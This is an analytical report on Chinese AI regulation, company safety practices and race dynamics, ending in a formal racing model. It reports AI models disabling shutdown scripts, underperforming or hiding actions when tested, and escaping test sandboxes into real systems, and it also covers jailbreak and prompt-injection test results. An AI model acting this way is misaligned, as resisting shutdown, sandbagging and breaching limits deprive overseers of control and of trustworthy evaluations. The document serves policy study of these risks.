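Of the 31 risks in the standard, eight concern "core socialist values", a heading that includes subversion and separatism, and nine concern discrimination. Most of the others concern unfair business practices and violations of people's rights, including privacy. In one short passage, TC260 also told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or alter itself, and to watch for people using AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these risks.

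Registration also comes too late to catch some of the dangers that most worry researchers, because the measures cover only services offered to the public in China. A laboratory would not have to register an unreleased model that it used to help build the next one, and recursive self-improvement would probably begin with that kind of internal use.

### From April to July 2023

The CAC published a draft of the measures on 11 April 2023, a little over four months after ChatGPT appeared. The final text came out on 13 July and was much easier on companies:

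| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Companies must guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Companies must take effective steps to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment | Every public service | Services that can influence public opinion |
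| Banned output | Retrain the model within three months so that it doesn't recur | Retrain, with no deadline |
| Users' identity | Real names required | No such rule in the measures |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for some violations | None specified; regulators rely on other laws |
| Models not offered to the public | No explicit exemption | Exempt |

The CAC said the final text was meant to promote the healthy development of generative AI and address risks such as false information and breaches of privacy. It didn't mention competition with the United States. But the CAC had written the draft alone, while seven government bodies signed the final version, including the economic planner and the science ministry, whose job is to promote growth. They added a passage encouraging innovation. Both versions supported domestic algorithms, and the final one also supported domestic chips.

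Officials were very likely thinking about competition, since Baidu and other Chinese companies had chatbots waiting for approval while people around the world were using an American one. But some of the changes can be explained without rivalry. A language model produces probable text, and nobody knew how to guarantee that it would always be true, so even a regulator with no foreign rival would have had to drop the demand for truthful output or ban the product. Chinese lawyers and engineers made this point publicly at the time.

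The officials who softened the draft kept the ban on content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, and they kept the security assessment for chatbots. The draft had no protections against dangerous capabilities or loss of control for them to remove. The government gave way on accuracy, paperwork and penalties when they hindered an industry it wanted, but this episode is not evidence of what it would do if a serious frontier safety rule hindered that industry.

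### The missing AI law and the amended Cybersecurity Law

In June 2023 the State Council put a comprehensive AI law on its legislative plan for the year, and again in 2024. The 2025 plan did not list such a law and included only a commitment to advance legislation for AI's "healthy development". The government did not announce that it had abandoned the idea or explain the change.

Scholars had meanwhile written drafts of their own. One, by a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would have required a government permit for any kind of AI on a "negative list" of risky types. Unlike the 2023 measures, such a list could have covered frontier models and could have applied before a company released anything.

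A plausible reason for the delay is that China wants to keep up with America, and a permit system would slow the best Chinese laboratories first. Another is that China can make AI rules quickly through the CAC, while a law passed by the legislature is much harder to revise when the technology changes. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written in September 2025, describes a government that had become more cautious about regulating and was in no hurry to issue binding rules. This fits the disappearance of the law, though it slightly overstates the caution, because the binding labelling rules had taken effect two weeks earlier.

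China has not dropped the idea of a broader AI law. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But Sun's ministry has little power over domestic rules, and research on a law can go on for years.

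The legislature did add an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, through amendments adopted in October 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026. Most of the article is about support for basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power. It also says that the state will improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. Lawmakers presented the article as a response to the need to both govern and promote AI, and again did not cite competition.

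The article imposes duties on the state but not on AI developers. A ministry could later use it as the legal basis for stricter rules, but a company that ignores the risk of losing control of a model does not violate it. The amendments are stricter on other matters. They raised the maximum fine for security failures from 1 million yuan to 10 million, for example when a failure disables critical infrastructure, and increased fines for platforms that fail to stop banned content.

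### Three versions of a warning

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024, gives the fullest official account of AI's dangers. Its warnings about loss of control have become more concrete with each edition.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) ended its list of risks with the possibility that AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and attempt "to seize control from humans". The committee put this under "ethical risks", next to discrimination. Its first remedy for ethical risks was to filter training data and verify outputs, which would do little to stop an AI from copying itself. The list did not include models that mislead their testers, or AI that speeds up its own development. It mentioned "deceptive interactions" only as a cause of data leaks.

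The framework's second version, published on 15 September 2025, said that progress had gone "beyond expectation", citing reasoning models and small open-source models that almost anyone could run. It now said AI might make sudden "leaps" in intelligence, then replicate itself and compete with humanity for control, according to Jiang's (2025) China Daily report, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. It also added preventing loss of control to the framework's governing principles. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said this principle was meant to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival.

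The 2025 version also had better remedies. Sheehan and Singer note that it called for people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in extreme situations. To keep models from teaching people to make weapons, it proposed leaving sensitive nuclear, biological and chemical material out of the training data. For flaws that spread from open-source models, it proposed only more thorough assessment.

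A one-click control helps only if the model does not block it. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, cites industry reports that some models, when told to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their task. Others reportedly detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done. In other reported cases, models broke out of their isolated environment and into real outside systems to get a better test score. The framework names no company, but the last example closely matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. According to the framework, such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt AI systems and whether safety tests can be trusted.

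According to the preface, AI has "already shown" a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升), and people should watch whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. The frightening passages in the two earlier versions were about the future. An official body in Beijing has now accepted, at least on paper, one of the main premises of Western researchers who fear superintelligence.

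The remedies for AI agents have become correspondingly detailed. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a column in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, compares them to personnel management. Each agent gets its own identity and the fewest permissions it can work with. A person has to approve its high-risk actions, and when the agent is retired, somebody cancels its credentials and shuts down any processes still running. These precautions are sensible for an office assistant but would be less reliable against a model that could obtain new credentials on its own, which is the behaviour that worried the drafters.

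### Where competition enters the framework

Officials have given a different reason for each version, and none of them is competition. The first was to put Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into effect, the second to keep up with technical breakthroughs, and the third, according to the official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), to respond to new trends in AI and new challenges in governing it.

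The text still reflects the rivalry. Since 2024 TC260 has listed foreign export controls among AI's inherent safety risks because they could cut off China's supply of chips, software and tools. In 2026 the committee added services to the supplies at risk. OhmyNews observes that Americans usually use "AI risk" to mean that the technology escapes human control, whereas for Beijing it also includes technology that disturbs the order of state and society, with American restrictions among the causes. This broader meaning reflects the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. Under this definition, a company that helps China catch up also makes AI safer, even though a shortage of Nvidia chips doesn't make any model more dangerous.

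The principles in the 2026 version make innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and the prevention of risk the "starting point and end goal" (出发点和落脚点). The 2024 version also included an instruction to "prioritize" innovation, paired with the same promise about risk, so the phrase "first priority" does not prove that Beijing has put the race above safety. The wording repeats an old compromise and gives little indication of which goal wins when they conflict.

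Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, addressed such conflicts in a state television interview, reprinted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He recommended a "dynamic balance", with stricter safeguards where the risk is higher and looser ones where it is lower. He also rejected American calls for a slowdown that treated Chinese progress as a threat to US security. His principle is reasonable, but it depends on measuring the risk well.

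Chinese officials admit they can't yet do that reliably. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technical support centre, said that routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails was still lacking and urgently needed, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Detecting a model that hides its abilities is harder than solving these ordinary engineering problems.

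### Does any of it bind?

Companies can legally ignore the framework. Wen called it a guide, but also a "yardstick" that regulators can use to judge a company. A Chinese firm that needs the CAC's approval for its next chatbot has good reason to take the CAC's advice on other matters, so the framework probably influences companies more than a voluntary document would in America. It is hard to say how much more, because there is little public evidence of that kind of pressure.

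Guidance can also become rules. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the voluntary one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began in 2022, and expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Four months after the first version was released, TC260 published a plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second version, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

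So far, China has made only some of its AI standards compulsory. A Chinese standard's prefix shows its force. GB means compulsory, GB/T recommended and GB/Z guidance only. The standard for labelling AI content is compulsory, but the one on agents' identities, which OhmyNews cites, is only guidance. TC260 published ethics guidelines for AI applications in May 2026, but these create no new rules, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026), a notice from a European office that follows Chinese standards.

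This could change first with AI agents. Also in May, the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines that name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and undoing an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a longer Reuters account in The Standard, reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world.

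A compulsory standard would matter more than all three versions of the framework if it required developers to show that they could stop their agents. But it could deal mainly with passwords, permissions and personal data, which are easier to inspect. The drafters will have to choose between these approaches, and companies will lobby them, as they did in 2023.

The 2026 framework also offers developers some relief by recommending regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings in which companies can try new products, make mistakes and correct them. OhmyNews reports that these would come with entry conditions for each industry and exemptions from liability. Regulators elsewhere also use sandboxes. Officials can learn about a product from a well-run sandbox before millions of people use it, but a favoured company could use a badly run one to avoid the rules.

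### What the authorities punish

Published enforcement cases are mostly about content, fraud and missing paperwork. In spring 2023, police in Gansu province detained a man who had used ChatGPT to make up a story about a train crash that killed nine people, then posted versions of it through many accounts to attract readers. That August, shortly before the generative AI measures took effect, Apple removed many ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store.

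The largest published figures come from a CAC campaign against the misuse of AI that began in April 2025. By June the CAC reported that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, deleted more than 960,000 pieces of illegal content, and penalised about 3,700 accounts. The campaign's targets included apps that "undress" people in photographs, tools for cloning voices and faces without consent, and services that had never registered.

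These numbers show that the CAC has the staff and the will to police thousands of small products within a few weeks. They are less useful as a measure of safety, because campaigns produce large totals when officials know they will have to report them, and every deleted post counts the same. The CAC did not say how many of the 3,500 products belonged to big developers, or how many soon came back under another name.

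None of these cases was about a model with dangerous abilities. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has since become an obvious candidate for such a case. In August 2026 researchers said it had got past a sandbox that the British AI Security Institute was using to test it. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems. Reuters reported both events without mentioning any action against Moonshot, and it is hard to see which binding rule the company would have broken.

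### Two readings of the rules

On one reading, China regulates AI more tightly than the United States, despite the rivalry. Chinese companies must register chatbots before launch, label their output and accept inspections. American companies face no comparable federal requirements. The foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun encouraged this reading in September 2026 by saying that Beijing puts equal emphasis on development and security, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

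On the other reading, the government regulates what threatens the Party and relies on advice for frontier risk. Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. They also judge that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric. For example, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026), Beijing was alarmed when the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model that finds security flaws automatically, and pushed Chinese companies to match it.

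Sorting the rules by risk helps to choose between the two:

| Risk | Main Chinese instrument | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Content that challenges the Party | Registration and security assessment | Yes |
| AI content passed off as real | Labelling rules and standard, 2025 | Yes |
| Misuse of personal data | 2023 measures and privacy law | Yes |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Rules on human-like chatbots, July 2026 | Yes |
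| Agents that exceed their instructions | Guidelines of May 2026; compulsory standard being drafted | Not yet |
| Help with making weapons | AI Safety Governance Framework | No |
| Models that deceive testers or resist shutdown | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2026 | No |
| Self-accelerating AI progress | Preface to the 2026 framework | No |

The second reading fits better, but "what threatens the Party" is too narrow a description of what Beijing regulates, because labels, privacy rules and limits on companion chatbots also protect ordinary people. Beijing tends to regulate harms that officials have already seen rather than harms they expect. On frontier risks, though, some American companies now have more legal duties than Chinese ones. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish how they will manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents,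 and Chinese law has no equivalent.

Competition is only one possible reason for that gap. Chinese models have mostly trailed American ones, so a regulator in Beijing could reasonably have expected the worst dangers to appear in the United States first. Reliable tests for deception and loss of control barely exist anywhere, and a compulsory test that doesn't work would only create paperwork. Sheehan and Singer think Chinese policy advisers hope flexible standards and evaluations will be enough, without burdensome regulation. That hope could come from the rivalry, from a wish for economic growth or from doubts about what regulators can do well.

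The content rules are stronger evidence of Beijing's priorities. Complying with them takes Chinese companies time and money and makes their models somewhat less useful, a burden American companies don't share. A government that thought national survival depended on winning the AI contest would be tempted to suspend the rules for its best laboratories. Beijing softened them in 2023 but has kept them through three years of worsening rivalry. It evidently thinks political control is worth some loss of speed. It has not yet asked its companies to accept a similar burden to protect against a model that won't shut down.

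## What Chinese AI companies do about safety

Since China's binding rules barely address frontier risks, companies decide largely for themselves how to handle them. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are young firms that publish many of their models as open weights. Alibaba publishes some models and keeps others closed, and has a large cloud and shopping business to support. Huawei matters mostly because it supplies chips to the rest. The best recent evidence of how such companies react to a danger comes from April 2026, when an American competitor announced a model it considered too dangerous to release.

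### The reaction to Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software, and had once escaped a restricted test environment and leaked information to the internet. Anthropic did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 12 partners, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. No Chinese company took part. A representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access and was immediately refused, according to a New York Times report relayed by The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*.

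Few Chinese commentators doubted Anthropic's claims. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions, includes one from an anonymous security researcher who thought Anthropic's model would let unskilled people carry out attacks and approved of letting big companies check their systems first. A writer for entrepreneurs compared selling access to the model to "collecting protection money".

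Analysts in China at the consultancy IDC worried that the dangers Anthropic warned about would leave China exposed, because Chinese security firms would get neither Mythos nor early information about fixes. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found flaws.

In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) turned this into an argument about the whole country. Li Yan is an official at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. The article calls Glasswing an "exclusive AI club" and describes independent Chinese capability as a matter of "fundamental national interests". This comes closer to presenting AI as a matter of national survival than Xi has in his speeches on AI. But Li was writing in English for foreign readers, and the grave threat the article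 describes is a complete blockade of models, computing power and technical standards, which China doesn't currently face.

Zhou Hongyi, who founded the security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone, according to Shen's *Mutually assured disruption?* (2026). On 24 June he presented his own tool for finding flaws, Tulongfeng, as "China's version of Mythos". He said Chinese models were 20 to 30 per cent behind in basic ability and the country could not wait for them to catch up, according to The Straits Times' *China’s 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). The company said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, of which the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105. Reuters could not verify the company's claim. Zhou sells security software, so he benefits both from alarm about Mythos and from claiming to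 have an answer to it.

The government's reaction is harder to document. The Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint says Beijing pushed companies to match Mythos but mentions no order, budget or deadline, so the push could have been a formal instruction or a few pointed remarks at a meeting. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said in August that officials feared Washington might use such models against China, according to OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* reported that the officials also asked why Anthropic had denied China access for normal purposes, but had no immediate plan to act against the company.

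Beijing was also considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced AI models. In the weeks before July, the commerce ministry discussed the limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. Officials raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. The limits might cover open-weight models, and might apply only to future models. They would make it harder for a criminal abroad to get a dangerous Chinese model, but officials said their concern was protecting a national asset.

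### Z.ai's answer

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, grew out of a university laboratory and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3 and compared it with Mythos 5, a later version of Anthropic's model. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* gives the company's results:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: find flaws in code and confirm they are real | 84.5% | 83.8% |
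| ExploitBench: turn flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks finished in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 |

Z.ai claimed to match Mythos at finding flaws but admitted it was well behind at exploiting them. Exame's *Chinesa Z.ai diz que novo modelo supera Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that Mythos was so alarming because of its ability to exploit flaws. When the Wall Street Journal later wrote that Z.ai said it had matched the technology, it overstated the company's own figures. Those figures were also unverified, and Z.ai, as a listed company, has an obvious interest in comparing well with the world's best-known security model.

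An outside test gives some support to the claim about finding flaws. The American security firm Semgrep tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found that with extra prompting the model could match Mythos at finding flaws, according to Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance*. Z.ai had already published that version's weights in June.

The company was more cautious with GLM-5.3. It said it would wait about two weeks before public release, to finish security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. It added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only verified users would get the most sensitive functions. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly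 given safety as a reason for delaying the release of open weights.

Two weeks is short, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the screening and monitoring or train away the refusals. Z.ai defends openness by arguing that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software also need strong tools, and it promised to audit some of their projects. This is a fair answer to the problem IDC described. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University adds that an open model from Z.ai reportedly helped contain the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July.

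### Did the warning slow anyone down?

The reaction was mostly to speed up. Zhou, Li and unnamed officials treated a dangerous American model as a reason for China to have one too. By August, ByteDance was reportedly building a rival to Mythos, according to Semafor's *China’s AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026). This evidence includes no case of a Chinese company halting a model's training because of what Anthropic had found.

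But it is hard to say how much faster anyone worked as a result. Z.ai had put its resources into coding since early 2025, more than a year before Mythos, and models that write code well tend to become good at finding mistakes in it. The company said GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 with longer and more varied training, so it would probably have built something similar anyway. 360, whose business is security, was responding more directly to Mythos.

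Anthropic had warned of a danger and, at the same time, shown that a rival country had a powerful tool that China could not buy. Chinese officials would probably have wanted the tool even if Anthropic had never called it dangerous. So the episode is good evidence that a rival's new capability speeds up Chinese work, but weaker evidence about how Chinese companies respond to a warning alone.

The warning helped change how Z.ai released its model. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, written in July, notes that both GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out without visible close scrutiny. A month later Z.ai announced its delay and a programme for trusted users that resembled Anthropic's. The company may have acted out of caution, on informal advice from regulators, or because its customers now expected it. ChinaTalk's contributors disagreed about what Beijing would do next, and one added that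 everyone who knows enough to brief the government about a model's dangers also has a stake in the AI race.

### Self-improvement and "extreme safety governance"

On 11 July, five weeks before GLM-5.3, Z.ai's founder Tang Jie sent his staff a letter titled "The Giant Wave Has Arrived". It announced the company's "Touch High" plan (摸高) to spend the next two years pursuing AGI rather than short-term income. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High" Plan* lists four priorities: long tasks, teams of autonomous agents, "fully self training" and safety governance.

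Self-training is another name for recursive self-improvement. In the full Chinese text, published by Wallstreetcn, Tang writes that AI can already write code, prepare data and train other AI. He wants models to create new knowledge by competing against each other. He also wants a system that can rewrite its own code inside a secure sandbox, so that its progress is no longer held back by "the physical limits of human engineers". He says speed matters most in the era of large models.

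Tang then says he most wants to stress the fourth priority, "extreme safety governance" (极致安全治理). Its largest commitment is to mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's decisions from its internal calculations. If it succeeded, engineers might be able to see when a model was hiding something instead of having to trust its answers. Tang also promises to build human ethics, social norms and national law into the model's values rather than add safety patches afterwards. He cites an overseas company's decision to withhold its best model as a reason to study superintelligence and its control together.

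The size of the promise is unclear. Tang's phrase, 百亿级资源 (resources on the scale of ten billion), names no currency. The Wall Street Journal reads it as billions of dollars, while OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나* reads it as ten billion yuan, or about $1.4 billion. The yuan reading is more natural in a Chinese letter. Even ten billion yuan would be about six times the annual recurring revenue of Z.ai's model platform, which was 1.7 billion yuan in March 2026. Z.ai is worth more than a trillion Hong Kong dollars and could raise that much, but the letter gives no schedule for spending it, and "resources" could include computing time the company would have used anyway.

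Tang's two aims also conflict in practice. Interpretability research is slow and uncertain, and nobody can yet explain most of what happens inside a large model. Self-training could produce new models faster than researchers can examine the old ones. The letter ends by declaring that anything short of the summit is failure. It doesn't say that Z.ai would pause self-training if interpretability fell behind, which is the commitment that would matter most.

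Still, by November Tang was arguing publicly that self-improving AI was a critical path to AGI and would create new risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026). A Bloomberg column carried by Mint reports that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks many Westerners underestimate China's progress in this kind of work, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

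### Eric Xu's argument

In September 2026 Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, gave a different reason for going faster. He told reporters in Shanghai that American companies have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, so they might see risks that Chinese developers cannot. He concluded that Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*. He also called for a balance between development and managing risk.

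His premise is reasonable. Some dangerous behaviour appears only in capable models, since a system that can't find a flaw in a sandbox can't escape through it. Qian told the Wall Street Journal that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster. Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the newspaper that an existential threat seemed remote when their models still trailed America's by months or more.

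But a company only months behind will meet the dangers of today's leading models fairly soon. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index of model intelligence in July and ninth by mid-September, as newer American models overtook it. Kimi K3 had already got past the limits of a test environment when Xu spoke. A recent DeepSeek paper, with Liang Wenfeng among its authors, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". So at least two Chinese companies had models capable enough to show part of what Xu said they could not yet perceive.

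Even if his premise is true, his conclusion doesn't follow, because developers can learn about a risk from other people's accidents. China's 2026 safety framework, for example, cites models that disabled shutdown scripts. A Chinese laboratory could repeat those experiments on its existing models at modest cost. A laboratory that waits to experience a risk directly may get no warning before an accident.

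Huawei also has a commercial interest in the advice, because faster development would bring it more orders. It is the main domestic supplier of equipment for training advanced models, and Xu said the same day that it could not make enough to meet demand. But his view was not unusual in China. In *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques*, Hall, Pan and Baptista describe Chinese researchers and state media who saw American calls for a slowdown as a way to preserve the American lead.

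### What companies have promised

Chinese companies were making safety promises before Mythos. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories agreed to publish a framework by February 2025 describing which risks they would find intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to them. Zhipu missed that deadline. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, signed domestic commitments under an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them and be more open about their safety work. The domestic commitments don't set thresholds at which a company must stop.

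In July 2025, Concordia AI and the state-backed research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory published the most developed Chinese framework for frontier risk. It sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that a model must not cross. The laboratory tested a range of Chinese and foreign models and reported that none had crossed a red line. It also develops models, so it had an interest in the results, but it published its methods for others to criticise.

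Xiao Qian notes that Alibaba banned Anthropic's Claude from internal use in 2026 after China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in the model. This was Alibaba's best-documented precaution that year. It may have been a sensible protection against an American supplier, but it did nothing to protect anyone from Alibaba's own models.

### What testers have found

In a September 2025 paper in the journal *Nature*, DeepSeek rated the basic safety of its R1 model as moderate, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It said that an extra filter on its own service raised the model's safety to a high level. Downloaded copies of R1 do not include that filter.

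The American company Cisco tested R1 in January 2025 with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania. They used an automated method to get round the model's refusals on 50 harmful requests, chosen at random from a standard set. R1 blocked none of them. GPT-4o let through 86 per cent, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 96 per cent and OpenAI's o1-preview 26 per cent. Fifty requests is a small sample, and Cisco sells protection for AI systems. Llama's result also makes it hard to attribute R1's failure to anything specifically Chinese.

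The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a larger evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones in September 2025. When testers used a common technique for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip export controls and promotes American AI, so it had an interest in DeepSeek doing badly. That interest can't easily explain such a large gap in compliance, though the choice of tests and models could have widened it.

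Huawei's work shows that a Chinese developer may count blocking political speech as a safety success. In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University presented a version of R1 that they had retrained for safety. Reuters reported their claim that it blocked nearly all common harmful content, in which they included both politically sensitive speech and incitement to crime. The success rate fell to 40 per cent when users disguised requests through role play or coded text. Both results come from the developers' own tests.

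The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, rates how companies manage risk rather than how their models respond. In its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, outside experts graded eight companies on published documents and answers to a survey:

| Company | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

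The institute campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, and it grades every company harshly. Its method also favours companies that publish policies in the Western style over those that answer privately to a regulator. Even so, the three Chinese companies scored about the same as two rich American ones. They trail the best American laboratories, but not the American industry as a whole.

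These results are from 2025, and the models have since changed. GLM-5.3's safeguards came eight months after Z.ai received its D grade, so the grade doesn't measure how well they work.

### Why the safety work is thinner

Pressure to catch up is the explanation most directly tied to race framing, and Tang's emphasis on speed and Beijing's push to match Mythos are direct evidence of it. But this pressure is hard to separate from ordinary business competition. According to the Bloomberg column, China has nearly 1,000 large language models, so a company that delays a release may lose customers to a Chinese competitor long before it loses anything to America.

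A shortage of chips could also leave less computing power for safety research. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American computing power might be 10 to 100 times China's. A laboratory with so little to spare will be reluctant to use it on tests that do not improve the product. But Meta and xAI have plenty of chips and still got a D, and publishing a framework or saying what would make the company stop takes almost no computing power. A chip shortage can therefore explain missing experiments better than missing policies.

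The tests best isolate open-weight release as a cause, at least for misuse. Llama failed almost as badly as R1 even though a well-funded American company made it, and both models lose any outside filter once someone downloads them. But openness doesn't explain why a company would fail to check its own models for deception before releasing them.

Qian also told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese researchers lack the American culture of evaluating a technology's effects on society. At the January event, Yao Shunyu, a researcher at Tencent, said that Chinese researchers prefer problems that someone has already shown to be solvable. Finding out whether a model is hiding its abilities is not yet such a problem. These are the impressions of two well-placed people, and nobody has measured the difference between Chinese and American researchers. Tang's letter and the DeepSeek paper suggest that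 the culture is changing at the top of some companies.

Distance from the frontier would explain why Z.ai became more careful just as its model approached Mythos. If the race were the main influence, one might have expected Z.ai to hurry most then, when it had a chance to catch up publicly, but it waited two weeks. That is slight evidence for Xu's premise, but it comes from one release, and Z.ai could copy a precaution that Anthropic had already made respectable.

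The available evidence isn't enough to separate the effects of being behind, research culture and pressure to catch up much further, because the same few companies have been behind, inexperienced in safety research and in a hurry all at once. If a Chinese company takes a clear lead, being behind will no longer explain limited testing, and its next release will show whether it tests more thoroughly than it did before.

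## Theory: does treating the contest as vital make developers less careful?

Formal models show what must be true for a belief that the contest is vital to make developers careless, and what else could make them careless. But neither the models nor the record of Chinese companies can show whether pressure to catch up is what makes those companies less careful.

### The argument in premises

The argument has three premises:

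1. Leaders regard losing the contest as intolerable, or close to it.
2. Safety work costs time.
3. The rival will not wait.

If all three hold, each side will accept more risk than it would if it were developing AI alone, even if nobody is reckless. An official who could order six more months of tests, but thinks the rival would use that time to win, may sincerely judge that skipping the tests is less dangerous.

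For China, the evidence for the first premise is weaker than many people assume, since Xi has not called AI a matter of national survival. But the argument only requires that losing seem bad enough to justify some extra risk to avoid it, and ordinary talk of a race might be enough to create that impression.

The second premise is true of only some safety work. Rendall and colleagues hold that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. But customers won't pay for an agent that ignores its instructions, so a company has commercial reasons to fix this. The pressure to neglect safety is strongest for work that customers never notice, such as checking whether a model hides its abilities from testers. Z.ai's security checks on GLM-5.3 took about two weeks, but learning to read a model's internal calculations may take many years.

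The third premise is about what each side expects the other to do. A government that wrongly believes its rival is racing will act as if it is right, much as the US Air Force did when it overestimated Soviet missile production in the 1950s. So the argument could apply to Washington even if Beijing isn't racing to superintelligence.

### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who worked at or with Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, turned this reasoning into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). The model describes competing development teams, but the teams could equally be countries.

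Each developer has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The developer with the highest score, which is capability minus s, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A developer values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. The number e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much a developer minds a rival winning. At e = 0 a developer doesn't care who wins safely, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

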